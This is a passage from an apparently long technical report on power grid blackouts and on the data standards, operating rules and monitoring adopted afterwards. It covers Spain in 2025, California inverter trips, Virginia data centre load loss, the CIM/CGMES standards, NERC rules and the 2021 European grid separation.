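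These accounts concern different parts of the equation. Red Eléctrica's case against the plants that tripped is about F, the thresholds. The disputes over conventional stations, fixed power factors and unit scheduling are about a and v₀, which determine how fast the voltage rises and where it starts. Both sides can be right, since a cascade needs a large enough product of a and F′. The simulations suggest that absorbing more reactive power would alone have prevented the blackout. There is no equally clear result for correct trip settings, because nobody knows why most of the early plants tripped. On present evidence, differences in how devices measured and interpreted voltage helped start the cascade, while weak voltage control probably mattered more to its spread. The panel did not assign legal responsibility.

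### What Spain has changed

Spain's regulator, CNMC, approved a new voltage control procedure in June 2025. Wind and solar plants can volunteer to follow voltage instructions in real time, and the rest keep a fixed power factor. In July the government added synchronous condensers to the grid plan. These are spinning machines that absorb or supply reactive power without generating electricity.

Rapid voltage swings returned in September 2025. Red Eléctrica attributed them to plants that can change output almost instantly, to shorter trading intervals and to the lack of continuous voltage control from renewables. In October CNMC temporarily changed several procedures, mainly to make plants alter their output gradually and to settle schedules earlier. It extended the changes every two weeks, then adopted them in January 2026 for up to a year, pending review. Generators had objected to the cost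 and asked for a fuller study of the causes.

The rules on limits and measuring points have changed more slowly. Red Eléctrica says an update to the 1998 procedure had been awaiting approval since 2021. A June 2025 decree would have made the owners of shared networks jointly responsible for incidents, but it lapsed when parliament did not confirm it. In March 2026 CNMC was still recommending that Spain clarify and align the terms for the different measuring points. One option it raised was to transfer the shared networks to the public grid operators, which would make the measuring points coincide again.

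The European panel recommended that Spain apply the 420 kV ceiling, which would restore a margin of at least 15 kV between the operating range and the lowest required trip voltage. It also recommended that operators check protection settings and investigate every unexpected trip, including those in normal operation. Investigating such trips might have caught the problem on 22 April. The recommendations are voluntary.

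### Solar inverters and a frequency that never occurred

On 16 August 2016, smoke from the Blue Cut wildfire caused a series of short circuits on power lines in southern California. Protection relays cleared them correctly, but after one short circuit, solar plants stopped supplying nearly 1,200 MW, according to NERC's 2017 report on the disturbance. About 700 MW of this loss came from inverters, the electronics that turn a solar panel's direct current into alternating current. These inverters tripped because they had calculated a frequency below 57 Hz, although the grid's frequency never fell much below 59.9 Hz.

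A short circuit can shift the voltage wave abruptly, so that it crosses zero earlier or later than expected. At 60 Hz a cycle lasts 16.67 milliseconds. If a shift delays one crossing by 0.88 milliseconds, an inverter that times a single cycle measures 17.55 milliseconds, which corresponds to 57 Hz, even though no generator has slowed down. The inverter's reading describes only that cycle, while grid operators use "frequency" to mean a value common to the whole grid, which does not exist over one distorted cycle.

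NERC also found that some owners and manufacturers had misread its standard, which defined a range of voltages and frequencies within which plants must not trip. They thought plants had to trip outside that range, but the standard only permitted them to. Many inverters therefore had the same instantaneous trip setting, so a distortion lasting a few hundredths of a second disconnected hundreds of megawatts at once. Red Eléctrica later described a similar misreading.

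The manufacturer added a delay so that the inverters would wait out such distortions, and it seems to have worked. When another California fire, Canyon 2, caused faults in October 2017, solar plants lost roughly 900 MW, but NERC found no false frequency trips. Some inverters had instead tripped on overvoltage because they treated momentary peaks in the waveform as sustained high voltage, a similar error that the delay had not fixed. In July 2025 the US federal regulator FERC approved a standard that requires inverter-based plants to stay connected through specified disturbances.

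### Data centres that counted voltage dips

Customers can also disconnect together. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, as it does after most faults, but the short circuit was still there each time. NERC's January 2025 incident review reports six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault briefly lowered the voltage, and the relays cleared all six correctly.

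About 1,500 MW of data centre demand then left the grid, although no grid operator had disconnected it. The centres' backup systems could ride through a single voltage dip on batteries. But many also counted dips, and after typically three within a minute they switched the centre to its own supply until someone reconnected it by hand. Grid operators took a series of short dips to mean that protection was working and service would soon return to normal, while the backup systems were programmed to treat it as a sign of an unreliable supply. The operators did not know about the counters, so they had no reason to expect the loss.

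The Virginia event did not turn into a cascade because the loss of demand raised the voltage, moving it away from the low level that had set off the counters. In Spain, each disconnection raised a voltage that was already too high. The voltage in Virginia rose to about 7% above nominal and the frequency reached 60.05 Hz, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring the voltage down. A much larger loss of demand could push the voltage high enough to trip generators, which would raise it further, as happened in Spain. Because the counters are nearly uniform, the size of the loss depends mostly on how much computing load one fault can reach, and companies keep adding computing load in the same places.

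NERC set up a task force on large loads in 2024 and issued an alert in September 2025 that recommended how grid companies should study, connect and operate such loads, including how the loads behave when the voltage dips. Companies had to respond to the alert but did not have to follow its recommendations. In June 2025, Texas passed a law that lets its grid operator cut the supply to new loads of 75 MW or more in an emergency. That authority alone does not stop a data centre from disconnecting on its own.

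## The common data model for grids: how it was built and what it fixes

In 2003 FirstEnergy and its neighbours used different ratings for the same power line, and in 2006 E.ON Netz's control room worked without a relay setting that RWE said it had supplied. The industry's main remedy for mismatches in exchanged data is the Common Information Model (CIM), the international standard vocabulary and data structure for describing power grids. Engineers began it in the 1990s for a more commercial purpose, to let power companies combine software from different suppliers.

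### From one supplier's format to a European standard

Each power company traditionally ran its control centres on one supplier's software, which stored data in that supplier's own format. EPRI's *Common Information Model Primer* traces the CIM to a project in which the institute set out to write one shared set of definitions for the components of a grid. A shared format needs far fewer translators than linking every supplier's format directly to all the others. For the 15 suppliers in a 2010 European test, direct links would take 15 × 14 = 210 one-way translators. A common format would take 30, because each supplier needs one for export and one for import.

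EPRI handed the CIM to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a global standards body, in 1996, according to the slides *Introduction to CIM*. Four years later NERC found another use for it. NERC wanted to merge its regions' grid models to calculate more accurately how much power the lines could carry, but the regional coordination centres kept these models in incompatible databases. EPRI's *Report on Interoperability Test #5 of the Generic Interface Definition (GID) Standards* (2004) records that NERC required the centres to exchange models in CIM form by September 2001. Khadem's *Progress report on CIM XML for model exchange interoperability tests* (2001) describes a two-day meeting in Orlando in December 2000, where suppliers first tested their products with one another.

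NERC's standards had no legal force until 2007, so its mandate depended on the companies' cooperation. A common format also doesn't keep the numbers up to date. Almost two years after the deadline, companies still had different ratings for the Sammis-Star line.

The IEC published the first edition of the core standard in 2005, nine years after it took over the model. Its procedure is slow by design. National committees have five months to vote on a committee's draft, and two thirds of the votes must be in favour, with no more than a quarter against. Answering comments can take four months, a final vote takes two, and publication takes up to two more. Together these steps can take 13 months, after drafting that may take years. EPRI notes that users complain both that the standard takes too long and that it changes too often.

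In Europe, UCTE adopted the CIM in 2008 and organised a test in Paris in March 2009 (NettedAutomation, *IEC 61968 (CIM)*, 2009). Its successor, ENTSO-E, continued with it because it had to combine its members' grid models for a ten-year development plan, and because a 2009 EU regulation required it to adopt common tools for network operation. In August 2014, ENTSO-E approved version 2.4.15 of CGMES, the CIM-based standard by which European operators exchange grid models. The IEC published CGMES as a technical specification in 2017 and published version 3.0 as a full international standard in June 2021.

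By then, EU law required operators to build a common grid model, which a 2015 regulation defines as a Union-wide data set agreed between transmission system operators (quoted in a proposal for building the model, available from the British operator NESO). The law gave operators a reason to exchange models but didn't specify who should decide when everyone moved to a new version of the format. ENTSO-E's specialists complain in *Questions & Answers on CIM/CGMES Data Exchange Implementation* (2024) that the industry lost two years wondering who would decide on version 3.0.

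### How the CIM describes a grid

*Enabling Data Exchange and Data Integration with the Common Information Model* (Anderson, Stephan and McDermott, 2022) gives the example of an overhead line, which four common programs call "Line", "AC Line", "Line Section" and "Branch Device Type: Line". The programs also differ on whether its impedance is in ohms, ohms per unit of length, or "per unit" (a fraction of a reference value).

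The last difference, between ohms and per-unit values, can cause serious errors. For a 380-kilovolt line and a reference power of 100 megavolt-amperes, the reference impedance is 380² / 100 = 1,444 ohms. A line of 30 ohms therefore has a per-unit value of 30 / 1,444, or about 0.02. A program that read this as 0.02 ohms would treat the line as having almost no impedance and calculate that the line drew most of the power away from any parallel line.

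In the CIM, every such line belongs to one class, a category with a fixed list of properties, and its impedance is always in ohms for the whole length. Classes form a hierarchy. A breaker is a kind of switch, so a program that doesn't need to distinguish breakers can still treat one as a switch. Other relations describe how things connect. A line has a terminal at each end, which joins it to a node of the network. Measurements and limits can refer to a particular terminal, so the data can specify which end of the line a current refers to.

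Every object also has an identifier, usually a long random string, that stays the same when someone renames the object. This allows a company to send only its changes. If the company's software created new identifiers at every export, the receiver would see a power line disappear and an unknown one replace it, and would lose the link to any measurements it had attached to the original.

The full CIM contains much more than any one program needs. A profile selects the classes and properties for a particular use and specifies which ones a sender must include. NERC's profile covered what a coordinator needed to run a state estimator and simulate outages. ENTSO-E's profile divides a grid model into several files, including one for equipment, one for the current connections, and one for calculated voltages and flows. Equipment changes rarely, so operators can send that file once and update the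 others often.

A program that merges grid models from many companies needs a rule for whose version of each part to use. The CIM divides the grid into model authority sets, and only one company supplies the data for each set. All companies use the same copy of a separate boundary file, which lists the points where their grids join. Each company's model stops at the boundary and includes a stand-in for the power that flows across it. The merging program removes the stand-ins and connects the lines that end at the same boundary point.

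Software then checks the files against validation rules. A rule might require every line to have exactly two terminals. ENTSO-E recommends writing such rules in SHACL, a standard language for constraints on data, because any program that implements SHACL correctly should give the same result for the same file. Otherwise, one company's software could accept a file that another's rejects.

### One line with two sets of limits

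The line limits of November 2006 illustrate what this structure can do. If the line between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf crossed a national border, and the company at each end recorded its own limits in CGMES, each record would include the kind of limit and its permitted duration.

| End of the line | Kind of limit | Current | Permitted duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landesbergen | Permanent | 2,000 A | Unlimited |
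| Landesbergen | Temporary | 2,550 A | 3,600 seconds |
| Landesbergen | Tripping | 3,000 A | None |
| Wehrendorf | Permanent | 1,995 A | Unlimited |
| Wehrendorf | Tripping | 2,100 A | None |

To find how much current the line may carry for a time *t*, software looks up the highest current that each end permits for at least that long, and takes the lower of the two:

limit(*t*) = min [Landesbergen(*t*), Wehrendorf(*t*)]

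The 15-minute limit is 2,550 A at Landesbergen and 1,995 A at Wehrendorf, so the lower limit binds. At a current of 1,900 A, the operator at Landesbergen would see a margin of 95 A with both limits, but 650 A with only the Landesbergen records.

The software also has to compare each simulated current with the lower tripping value, 2,100 A. If an outage would push the current to 2,050 A, the line is overloaded and somebody has to relieve it. At 2,300 A, the relay opens the line, so the simulation should remove the line and calculate the flows again.

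A CGMES file can include a relay setting, because one of the format's limit types is the current at which protection opens a line before an operator could react. But a file can be valid without this value, so the format does not ensure that anyone sends it. A single current also cannot describe a relay that responds to the ratio of voltage to current, like the one that disconnected the Sammis-Star line in 2003. The full CIM has classes for relays, but European grid model files do not normally include them. The European Commission's 2017 rulebook separately requires neighbouring TSOs to exchange the protection settings of lines whose loss they simulate in their security checks.

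Missing data can also cause a mismatch. Suppose the company at Wehrendorf had sent only the line's thermal capacity, 2,000 A, as a permanent limit. One program might treat the missing temporary limit as a ban on overloads and stop at 2,000 A. Another might treat it as an omission and use the 2,550 A limit from the other end, which is well above the relay setting. MISO faced a similar ambiguity in 2003, when it found no entry for a line in the outage database.

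### What the tests found

Suppliers have tested the CIM by exchanging files and checking how the receiving program interprets them. Four suppliers, Alstom, Shaw PTI, SISCO and SNC Lavalin, met in Cleveland in November 2003, three months after the blackout, for the fifth test in the series that began in Orlando. They used a 100-node grid model.

In the most demanding test, a round trip, one supplier's program imported the model, calculated the flows and exported the model. A second supplier's program did the same with that file, and the first program then imported the result and recalculated the flows. If either program had changed an impedance or a connection, the results would have differed. Shaw PTI and SNC Lavalin completed the round trip successfully. Like a state estimator, the test would not have revealed a wrong line limit.

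EPRI recorded seven direct exchanges of the full model between pairs of suppliers, and six worked. In the one that failed, SNC Lavalin's program rejected a file from Shaw PTI that the official checker had accepted. Shaw PTI's program had dropped some measurement values when exporting the model and added its own measurements to hold line ratings, though EPRI does not say whether this caused the rejection. EPRI concluded that the checker also needed to test whether a file contained all the mandatory properties.

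Ownership was another problem. One curve, showing how much reactive power a generator can supply, could apply to machines in several substations, so it was unclear whether a company sending the model of a single substation should include it. The participants agreed that the sender should include the curve and the receiver should remove any duplicates.

The Brussels test of July 2010 was much larger. Fifteen suppliers brought 17 programs, and the test models ranged from 16 nodes to 21,000. ENTSO-E's *Interoperability Test “CIM for System Development and Operations” 2010* (2010) lists 31 planned tests, but participants did not run six of them because there were no models for them. In one extra test, a program used a shared boundary file to combine Belgian and Dutch grid models exported by different programs.

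Several of the problems the participants found were semantic. The table lists four of them, and its middle column is inferred from the proposed change.

| Problem in the standard | What could go wrong | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| No uniform sign for power flows and injections | One program takes another's generation for load | Positive for load, negative for generation |
| Limits had to refer to the equipment as a whole | The two ends of a line cannot have different limits | Attach limits to a terminal |
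| No account of how kinds of limit relate | Programs choose different limits as the binding one | Define each kind and its relation to the others |
| Target voltages could be in either of two files | Programs start from different voltages | Use the equipment file unless calculated values are available |

The participants immediately settled the second problem for ENTSO-E's profile and referred the others to the IEC. The current CIM uses the proposed sign convention for power flows. CGMES now labels limits as permanent, temporary or tripping, but these labels are part of a European extension to the international model, so a company elsewhere that uses only the core CIM does not have them.

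The programs did not achieve complete interoperability. Some information disappeared after a few exchanges because the test files contained data outside ENTSO-E's profile. The participants' first priority for the IEC was to separate the profiles for planning and operation, which describe substations at different levels of detail. A planning model often treats connected busbars as one node, while an operational model includes every breaker between them. Simulating the 2006 coupling of the two busbars at Landesbergen would have required an operational model. According to ENTSO-E's 2024 answers, CGMES 3.0 fixed earlier problems with mixing the two kinds of model.

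### Valid syntax, the same meaning and the same action

The record of 1,995 A at Wehrendorf, for example, has valid syntax if the number is in the right field of a well-formed file. The companies also share its meaning if both understand it as the current that the owner accepts at that end indefinitely. They could still disagree about what to do when the current reaches 1,900 A, as RWE and E.ON Netz did.

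In a comparison of the CIM with MultiSpeak, another American data standard, McNaughton and Saint (2007) divide interoperability more finely, into eight categories. The first three concern connections and messaging, the fourth the meaning of data, and the fifth the business context in which companies use it. The last three concern agreements between companies and the demands of regulators, which they place outside the technical scope. This boundary is sensible for a data standard, but it excludes much of what went wrong in 2006.

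ENTSO-E (2012) tested a CIM format for acknowledgements in electricity markets in July 2012. An acknowledgement can confirm that a message arrived and that the receiver's software accepted it, but it does not commit the receiver to do anything.

European operators have since extended the CIM towards shared action by adding Network Code profiles, which describe the outages an operator simulates, the lines it monitors for overloads, and the measures available to relieve those overloads. In 2006, a list of simulated outages would have shown RWE what its neighbour's "no violation" left out. Companies still need operating rules, beyond the profiles, that determine who has to use a measure, when, and at whose expense.

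### Live values and their quality flags

Grid models change over hours or months, while control centres need new measurements every few seconds. They commonly exchange these measurements through the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol (ICCP), which the IEC standardised as TASE.2. Two companies first agree on a list of values that each may receive. The sender then transmits those values at fixed intervals, when they change, or both.

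A value can come with quality flags. One flag marks it as valid, held over from an earlier reading, suspect or invalid. Another gives its source, which may be an instrument, a calculation, an estimate or manual entry. The sender can also add the time of the measurement. Companies can choose data types that omit the flags and the time, and the standard leaves each company to define "held" and "suspect". One control room might mark a value as held after ten seconds without an update and another after five minutes.

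A sender can flag data as bad only if it knows the data is bad. In January 2019 TenneT passed frozen power flow readings to Amprion without knowing that they were old. Under ICCP they would presumably have arrived marked as valid. A time stamp would have exposed the problem only if it showed when the original reading was taken, rather than when TenneT's computer last sent the value.

The receiver also needs to know which piece of equipment a value belongs to. A CIM file can provide this by linking the name of each ICCP value to a measurement in the grid model. The suppliers in Cleveland tested this with 20 values and did not need to change the CIM. But when SNC Lavalin's program exported the model, it left out the data that made the link. A company that received such a file would still have a valid grid model and a stream of live numbers, but would not know which number belonged to which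 line.

### Where mismatches remain

Companies often need data that the CIM does not cover, so they add extensions. EPRI's *Common Information Model Primer* (2023) describes one method, which restricts a free text field to a fixed list of values while keeping messages compatible with the common standard. This makes data more consistent inside the company, but a partner without the extension still treats the field as free text. If the company allows only "summer" and "winter" for a line rating, the partner can send "cold" and its own software will not detect an error.

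The meaning of a version label can also change while the label stays the same, as happened with IBM's share price in Frankfurt. ENTSO-E wrote in 2024 that nobody uses CGMES 2.4.15 any more, because the IEC and ENTSO-E had amended it several times since 2014. But ENTSO-E's *Common Grid Model Exchange Standard (CGMES) Library* still lists 2.4.15 as the version for building the common grid model, and PowSyBl's *Format specification*, the documentation of an open-source grid program, lists 2.4.15 and 3.0 as the versions it supports. Two programs could both support "2.4.15" but follow different amendments.

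Equipment inside substations commonly follows another standard, IEC 61850, which covers communication between relays, breakers and instruments. Its names and data structure differ from the CIM's, so a circuit breaker is a "Breaker" in the CIM and an "XCBR" in IEC 61850. An EPRI study concluded that one unified model could support both standards, according to a summary in ThomasNet's *Smart Grid Report explores IEC CIM and 61850 harmonization*. Until companies use such a model, somebody has to transfer information between the two. If an engineer lowers a relay's setting in the substation's data, the control room's limit, which is stored in a CIM model, may not change. IEC 61850 also has interoperability problems. A 2024 test identified more than 120, most of them in configuration files, according to Digital Substation.

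Validation cannot catch a wrong number that looks plausible. If someone enters 2,550 A as the permanent limit at Wehrendorf, the file has the right structure, the right unit and a believable value. A rule could flag that the limit exceeds the tripping value of 2,100 A, but only if the file contains the tripping value. A second rule could compare the limits at the two ends of the line, though the companies may have good reasons to set different ones.

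ENTSO-E acknowledges this gap. It assesses whether a supplier's software implements CGMES correctly, but in 2024 it had no test of whether an operator's data suited the purpose for which others used it, and none of the tools it offered checked this. Operators had asked for tests with real grid models but then declined to provide the models, for reasons of confidentiality. ENTSO-E called it a paradox that the industry spent heavily on repairing data exchanges and nothing on realistic test data. Its library now includes an open, synthetic test model called ReliCapGrid, which should help with software errors but not with an operator's own wrong entries.

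### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

European operators had expected their common grid model to go live in December 2021. TSCNET's *CorNet Milestone* reports that it went live on 1 December 2024 on the platform shared by Coreso and TSCNET, two centres that coordinate operators in their regions. A program on that platform merges the models that individual TSOs submit.

A year later, the operators were submitting more complete models, but the data platform they used to exchange them was still too slow. ENTSO-E reported in December 2025 that the platform had performed poorly in every release, which limited the use of the common model. The operators had already decided to replace it, and they approved the requirements for a new platform in November (ENTSO-E, 2025). Some operators were still joining the old platform in early 2026.

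The operators had also found that identical grid models could produce results that were hard to compare, because their programs used different settings for the power flow calculation. One program may let transformers adjust their ratios during the calculation, while another keeps them fixed. Both read the data correctly but calculate different flows. ENTSO-E responded by defining five standard sets of settings. It was also working to align the market schedules that operators use in their models. If one country's model shows exports of 1,000 MW and its neighbours' models show imports of only 800 MW, the merging program has to scale generation or demand to remove the difference.

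Software for CGMES 3.0 is available. DIgSILENT's *CGMES 3.0 Conformity* (2025) announced that the company's grid simulation program had passed the official assessment in April 2025. ENTSO-E regards version 3.0 as a minor update with a few incompatible changes, and has published tools for testing the conversion. ENTSO-E's *SV-IOP report* (2024) shows that its 2024 test still covered compatibility between versions. The Network Code profiles build on version 3.0, but the common grid model still uses an older version, which the IEC has withdrawn. Operators can combine the two only with workarounds and some loss of function.

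The May 2026 test focused on coordinated security analysis, in which operators jointly look for overloads and agree on remedies (ENTSO-E, 2026). ENTSO-E's specialists agreed on a revised release of the Network Code profiles in June, and the association approved another release, version 2.5, on 10 September.

Regular use will take longer. ENTSO-E's November 2025 schedule for tasks that rely on CGMES differs by region and extends beyond 2030. At that time, the Nordic operators were already exchanging their models in CGMES but did not use the common platform, and south-eastern Europe was still working out a new timetable.

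## Operating rules and shared monitoring adopted after blackouts

A common data model can label a limit correctly, but somebody still has to send the limit, enter it in the control room's software and act on it. After the blackouts of 2003 and 2006, governments and grid operators made rules for these steps. Most of these rules aim to stop one party from misreading another. Other measures, many of them older, limit the damage once something has gone wrong.

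### From voluntary guides to fines

The reliability standards of 2003 were vague and unenforceable. In its covering letter, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force called "first and foremost" for governments to make compliance with reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and a year later the federal regulator, FERC, put NERC in charge of the standards. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had proposed, together with a common glossary of their terms.

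From 18 June 2007, companies in the United States could be fined up to $1 million a day for violating mandatory reliability standards. According to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*, companies can report their own violations, and auditors look for others through audits and spot checks. Canada had to introduce mandatory standards separately, a process that the Government of Canada's *After the Blackout* (2015) describes.

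Industry volunteers still draft the standards that bind their own companies, as they did before 2003, but the standards now need approval from a regulator, FERC. According to Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?*, FERC can reject a standard or order changes but cannot write one itself.

### Instruction, repetition, confirmation

The Task Force also recommended tighter rules for spoken communication, especially in emergencies. The main result is three-part communication, in which one operator gives an instruction, the other repeats it, and the first confirms that the repetition is correct.

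In an invented example, a coordinator telephones a power station and orders, "At Riverside, reduce Unit 3 to 400 MW." The station's operator answers, "Reduce Unit 3 at Riverside by 400 MW." The coordinator notices the wrong word and replies, "Incorrect. Reduce Unit 3 at Riverside to 400 MW." The operator repeats the order correctly, and the coordinator says, "That is correct." If the unit had been running at 600 MW, the misheard order would have left it at 200 MW instead of 400 MW.

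The current American standard, NERC's *COM-002-4* (2017), requires the receiver to repeat the instruction, "not necessarily verbatim", or ask to hear it again. If the receiver doesn't respond, the sender must try something else. Some companies have stricter rules. For example, *Communications*, the rulebook of Snohomish PUD, a utility in Washington State, requires the receiver to restate the location, equipment and action exactly as spoken.

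Exact repetition helps catch misheard words, but two people can repeat the same words and still mean different things. In 2006, an E.ON Netz dispatcher could have repeated "1,990 amperes" exactly and still thought it was the current at which RWE's relay would open. A paraphrase such as "so your relay opens at 1,990" would have exposed the error. Operators can probably best avoid misinterpretation by repeating names and numbers exactly and putting the rest in their own words.

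An earlier version of the rule applied to "directives", an ambiguous word. In October 2009, a group of grid operators asked whether it included routine instructions, and NERC's trustees did not adopt an answer until February 2012. The industry had voted by 94.58% to restrict the requirement to declared emergencies, according to the law firm Balch & Bingham's bulletin *Trustees Decide on Interpretation of COM-002-2* (2012).

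The version FERC (2015) approved replaced "directive" with a defined term, "Operating Instruction", and also covered routine operations. In an emergency, any failure to use the three parts is a violation. At other times, auditors check whether a company has trained its staff, reviewed their conversations at least once a year and corrected mistakes. The standard took effect in 2016, twelve years after the Task Force's recommendation.

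The rule that operators must repeat back Operating Instructions would not have applied to the most important calls of 2003 and 2006. An Operating Instruction is a command to change or preserve the state of equipment, and the definition excludes general information and discussion of options. AEP's report to FirstEnergy that the Star-South Canton line had opened was information, and so was the safety limit RWE gave E.ON Netz. Repeating back AEP's report would not have helped much anyway, because FirstEnergy's operator understood it but didn't believe it.

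The standard also does not establish who may give orders. ITC, a transmission company, asked FERC whether one transmission operator could issue an Operating Instruction to another, and FERC declined to answer because the standard governs only how operators communicate. Three-part communication therefore works best where one party already has the right to command the other, which was not the case between RWE and E.ON Netz.

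### Data, ratings and relays

Other American standards deal with the data mismatches of 2003, when MISO received status information only about facilities that FirstEnergy considered "critical". NERC told FERC that two of these standards, IRO-010 and TOP-003, cover data exchange. They require coordinators and operators to write down which data they need, how often and by what deadline, and to send this specification to the companies that have the data. The receiver therefore decides what it needs, and the data it gets no longer depends on how the sender understands a word like "critical".

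The facility ratings standard, FAC-008, requires owners to document how they rate their equipment, including the weather they assume, and to give the ratings to the operators and coordinators who need them. A line's rating may not exceed that of its weakest component. Neighbouring companies can still assume different wind speeds, but they can find out that their assumptions differ. This resolves the mismatch in ratings for the Sammis-Star line, provided that everyone updates the rating they use.

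A third standard, PRC-023, limits how sensitive relays can be. Under its main criterion, a relay must not open a line at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, even when the voltage has fallen to 85% of normal. The rule is meant for cases like Sammis-Star, where a relay responded to heavy load as if it were a short circuit. It would also have made a difference in Germany in 2006, where RWE's relay was set at 2,100 A. Under the rule, a line rated at 2,000 A would need a relay set above 3,000 A. With such a wide gap between the rating and the relay setting, operators who respect the rating can safely operate without knowing the setting, so an error in sharing it between companies would not affect what they should do.

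NERC and its regional bodies enforce these standards in the same way as the rule on spoken instructions, with FERC above them.

### Seeing the neighbour's grid

European operators had made their handbook of technical rules binding by contract in 2005, a year before the split. UCTE's *Final Report* on the split recommended a stricter N-1 rule that would define which parts of neighbouring grids each company had to include, and would require simulations of failures outside a company's own area and regular automatic checks linked to the alarm system. The report also recommended that operators test remedies numerically in advance. Such a test would have shown E.ON Netz that coupling the busbars at Landesbergen would increase the flow it was trying to reduce.

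The EU made the wider check a legal requirement in 2017. Each TSO now has to simulate the failure of any outside element that could endanger its own grid. National regulators enforce the law, and the EU's energy regulation agency, ACER, monitors how operators carry it out.

A TSO needs its neighbours' data to run such checks, and it gets this data from the common grid model. The regional centre that merges the TSOs' models also checks the whole region for overloads a day ahead and again during the day, which nobody did in 2006. The centre can recommend a remedy but not impose one.

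In 2006, operators tried several times to reconnect the three parts of Europe's grid with only a partial view of them. They later built the ENTSO-E Awareness System, a shared display of the condition of every grid, for use during disturbances. Each TSO now declares its grid to be in one of five states: normal, alert, emergency, blackout or restoration. The 2017 law defines these states, so "emergency" should mean the same thing to operators in different countries.

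UCTE had also found that operators rarely trained together on simulators. European law now requires neighbouring TSOs to hold regular joint training sessions, so that staff learn how each other's grids work and practise communicating with their counterparts. Of these remedies, only training might help a dispatcher recognise that a neighbour who calmly states a number is giving an urgent warning.

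### Buffers that need no agreement

Reserves, automatic load shedding and planned separation do not depend on operators understanding one another. When the frequency falls, power stations that hold reserves raise their output within seconds. If it keeps falling, relays disconnect industrial customers whose contracts allow it, and at about 49 Hz they start to disconnect everyone else in blocks. The relays respond the same way whether a misread limit or a lightning strike caused the shortage.

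Planned separation works on a similar principle. If parts of a grid begin to fall out of step, relays open lines that engineers chose in advance, ideally leaving areas that can each balance their own supply and demand. A European regulation requires every TSO to have a defence plan made up of such measures, and American standards also require automatic load shedding.

In November 2006, reserves and load shedding restored normal frequency in the western and south-eastern areas within about 20 minutes. But some local distribution companies began reconnecting customers without consulting their transmission system operator (TSO), which made the recovery harder. Buffers such as reserves and load shedding also protect only against the kind of disturbance they were built for. In Spain in 2025, load shedding raised a voltage that was already too high.

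### The separation of 8 January 2021

Europe's grid split again on 8 January 2021, which tested both the operating rules and the shared monitoring adopted after earlier blackouts. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) is the report of an expert panel that, unlike the 2006 committee, included regulators as well as operators. The panel still relied on the operators' data without auditing it.

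That afternoon, about 5,800 MW was flowing from south-eastern Europe towards the north-west. The Balkans were warm and some countries there had just celebrated Orthodox Christmas, while western Europe was cold. Some of the power passed through Ernestinovo, a Croatian substation where a coupler joined two busbars. A relay protected the coupler against excessive current.

The Croatian operator, HOPS, received several alarms about the coupler between 12:00 and 14:00. Its dispatchers judged the situation stable, mainly because their simulations predicted no overload, and at 13:30 the actual flow was close to the prediction. After 14:00 the flow rose further and set off a permanent alarm. The dispatchers were still discussing remedies when the relay opened the coupler at 14:04:25. Transformers in the substation overloaded and disconnected, followed by a line in Serbia. Within 20 seconds, relays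 had opened lines from Romania to the Adriatic.

The grid model that HOPS sent for merging left out the coupler and represented the two busbars as a single point, as planning models often do, so the software at the regional centre and at neighbouring companies could not simulate the loss of the coupler. The file presumably looked complete to its recipients. This was partly a semantic mismatch, because "Ernestinovo" meant one node to them and two busbars with a fragile link to HOPS. But HOPS had not put the coupler on its own list of failures to simulate either, although it could analyse the substation's real layout by hand. HOPS understood the equipment best and still missed the danger, so its neighbours' misreading cannot be the main explanation.

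The causes were similar to those of 2006, even though Europe had since adopted a stricter N-1 rule, regional centres and a merged model. In both cases the security checks omitted a relay setting, and the last alarm came too late for anyone to act. The panel recommended that operators turn relay settings into operating limits and exchange them with neighbours, much as Europe's energy regulators had asked in 2007. The panel also wanted a prepared response for each alarm level, and models that include any coupler with a relevant limit.

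The Awareness System could not have warned anyone beforehand, since each operator declares its own state and HOPS, the Croatian operator, considered its grid stable. The system worked well after the grid split, when the affected operators declared their states so the rest of Europe could see how serious the event was. Under the emergency rules, Romania's operator should have led the effort to stabilise frequency in the south-east, but it was dealing with a major disturbance in its own grid. Serbia's operator took over because it had eight borders and could reach almost all the other operators. Operators in Croatia, Serbia and Bosnia agreed on three strong connection points before they began to rejoin the two areas.

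ENTSO-E concluded that operators handled the event better and more efficiently than the split of 2006. The figures mostly bear this out:

| | November 2006 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage in the west at the split | About 9,000 MW | About 5,800 MW |
| Lowest frequency in the west | About 49 Hz | 49.74 Hz |
| Customer demand cut by defence plans in the west | Nearly 17,000 MW | About 1,700 MW, all under contract |
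| Generation that disconnected | About 10,900 MW, in the west | About 5,200 MW, in both areas |
| Time until the grid was whole again | 38 minutes | 63 minutes |

The shortage in 2021 was about two thirds as large as in 2006, but the defence plans cut only a tenth as much demand. Better coordination cannot explain most of this difference, because the automatic devices acted within seconds or minutes. Reserves covered roughly the first 3,000 MW in both years, so the smaller shortage reduced the need for cuts more than proportionally. Fewer generators also disconnected, although some broke the rules by disconnecting while the frequency was within the range they had to tolerate. Reconnection took longer than in 2006. ENTSO-E's favourable judgement therefore rests mainly on how few customers lost power and how orderly the recovery was.

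Serbia Energy (2021) reports that parts of north-western Romania lost power for up to an hour and a half, so the damage was somewhat greater than "no major loss of load" suggests.

The rules also left a gap in the Balkans. Operators there outside the EU did not belong to any of the regions in which operators jointly calculate how much power can cross borders, although their lines carry some of the same flows. The panel asked for a lasting solution and left the question of whether the operators had complied with the rules already in force to a later legal analysis.

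Six months later, on 24 July 2021, the Spanish and Portuguese grids separated from the rest of the continental grid for about an hour and some customers lost power, according to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022). Neither event became a continental blackout, which is some evidence that the buffers work, but two separations within a year give little reason to think that efforts to prevent them are working.

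### Whether blackouts became rarer or smaller

A statistical test of the standards would compare North American blackouts before and after 2007, when the standards became mandatory. The best studies cover only the years before. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) found that large blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite better computers and communications. The study adjusted for growing demand and tested the results with and without hurricanes, ice storms and similar disasters.

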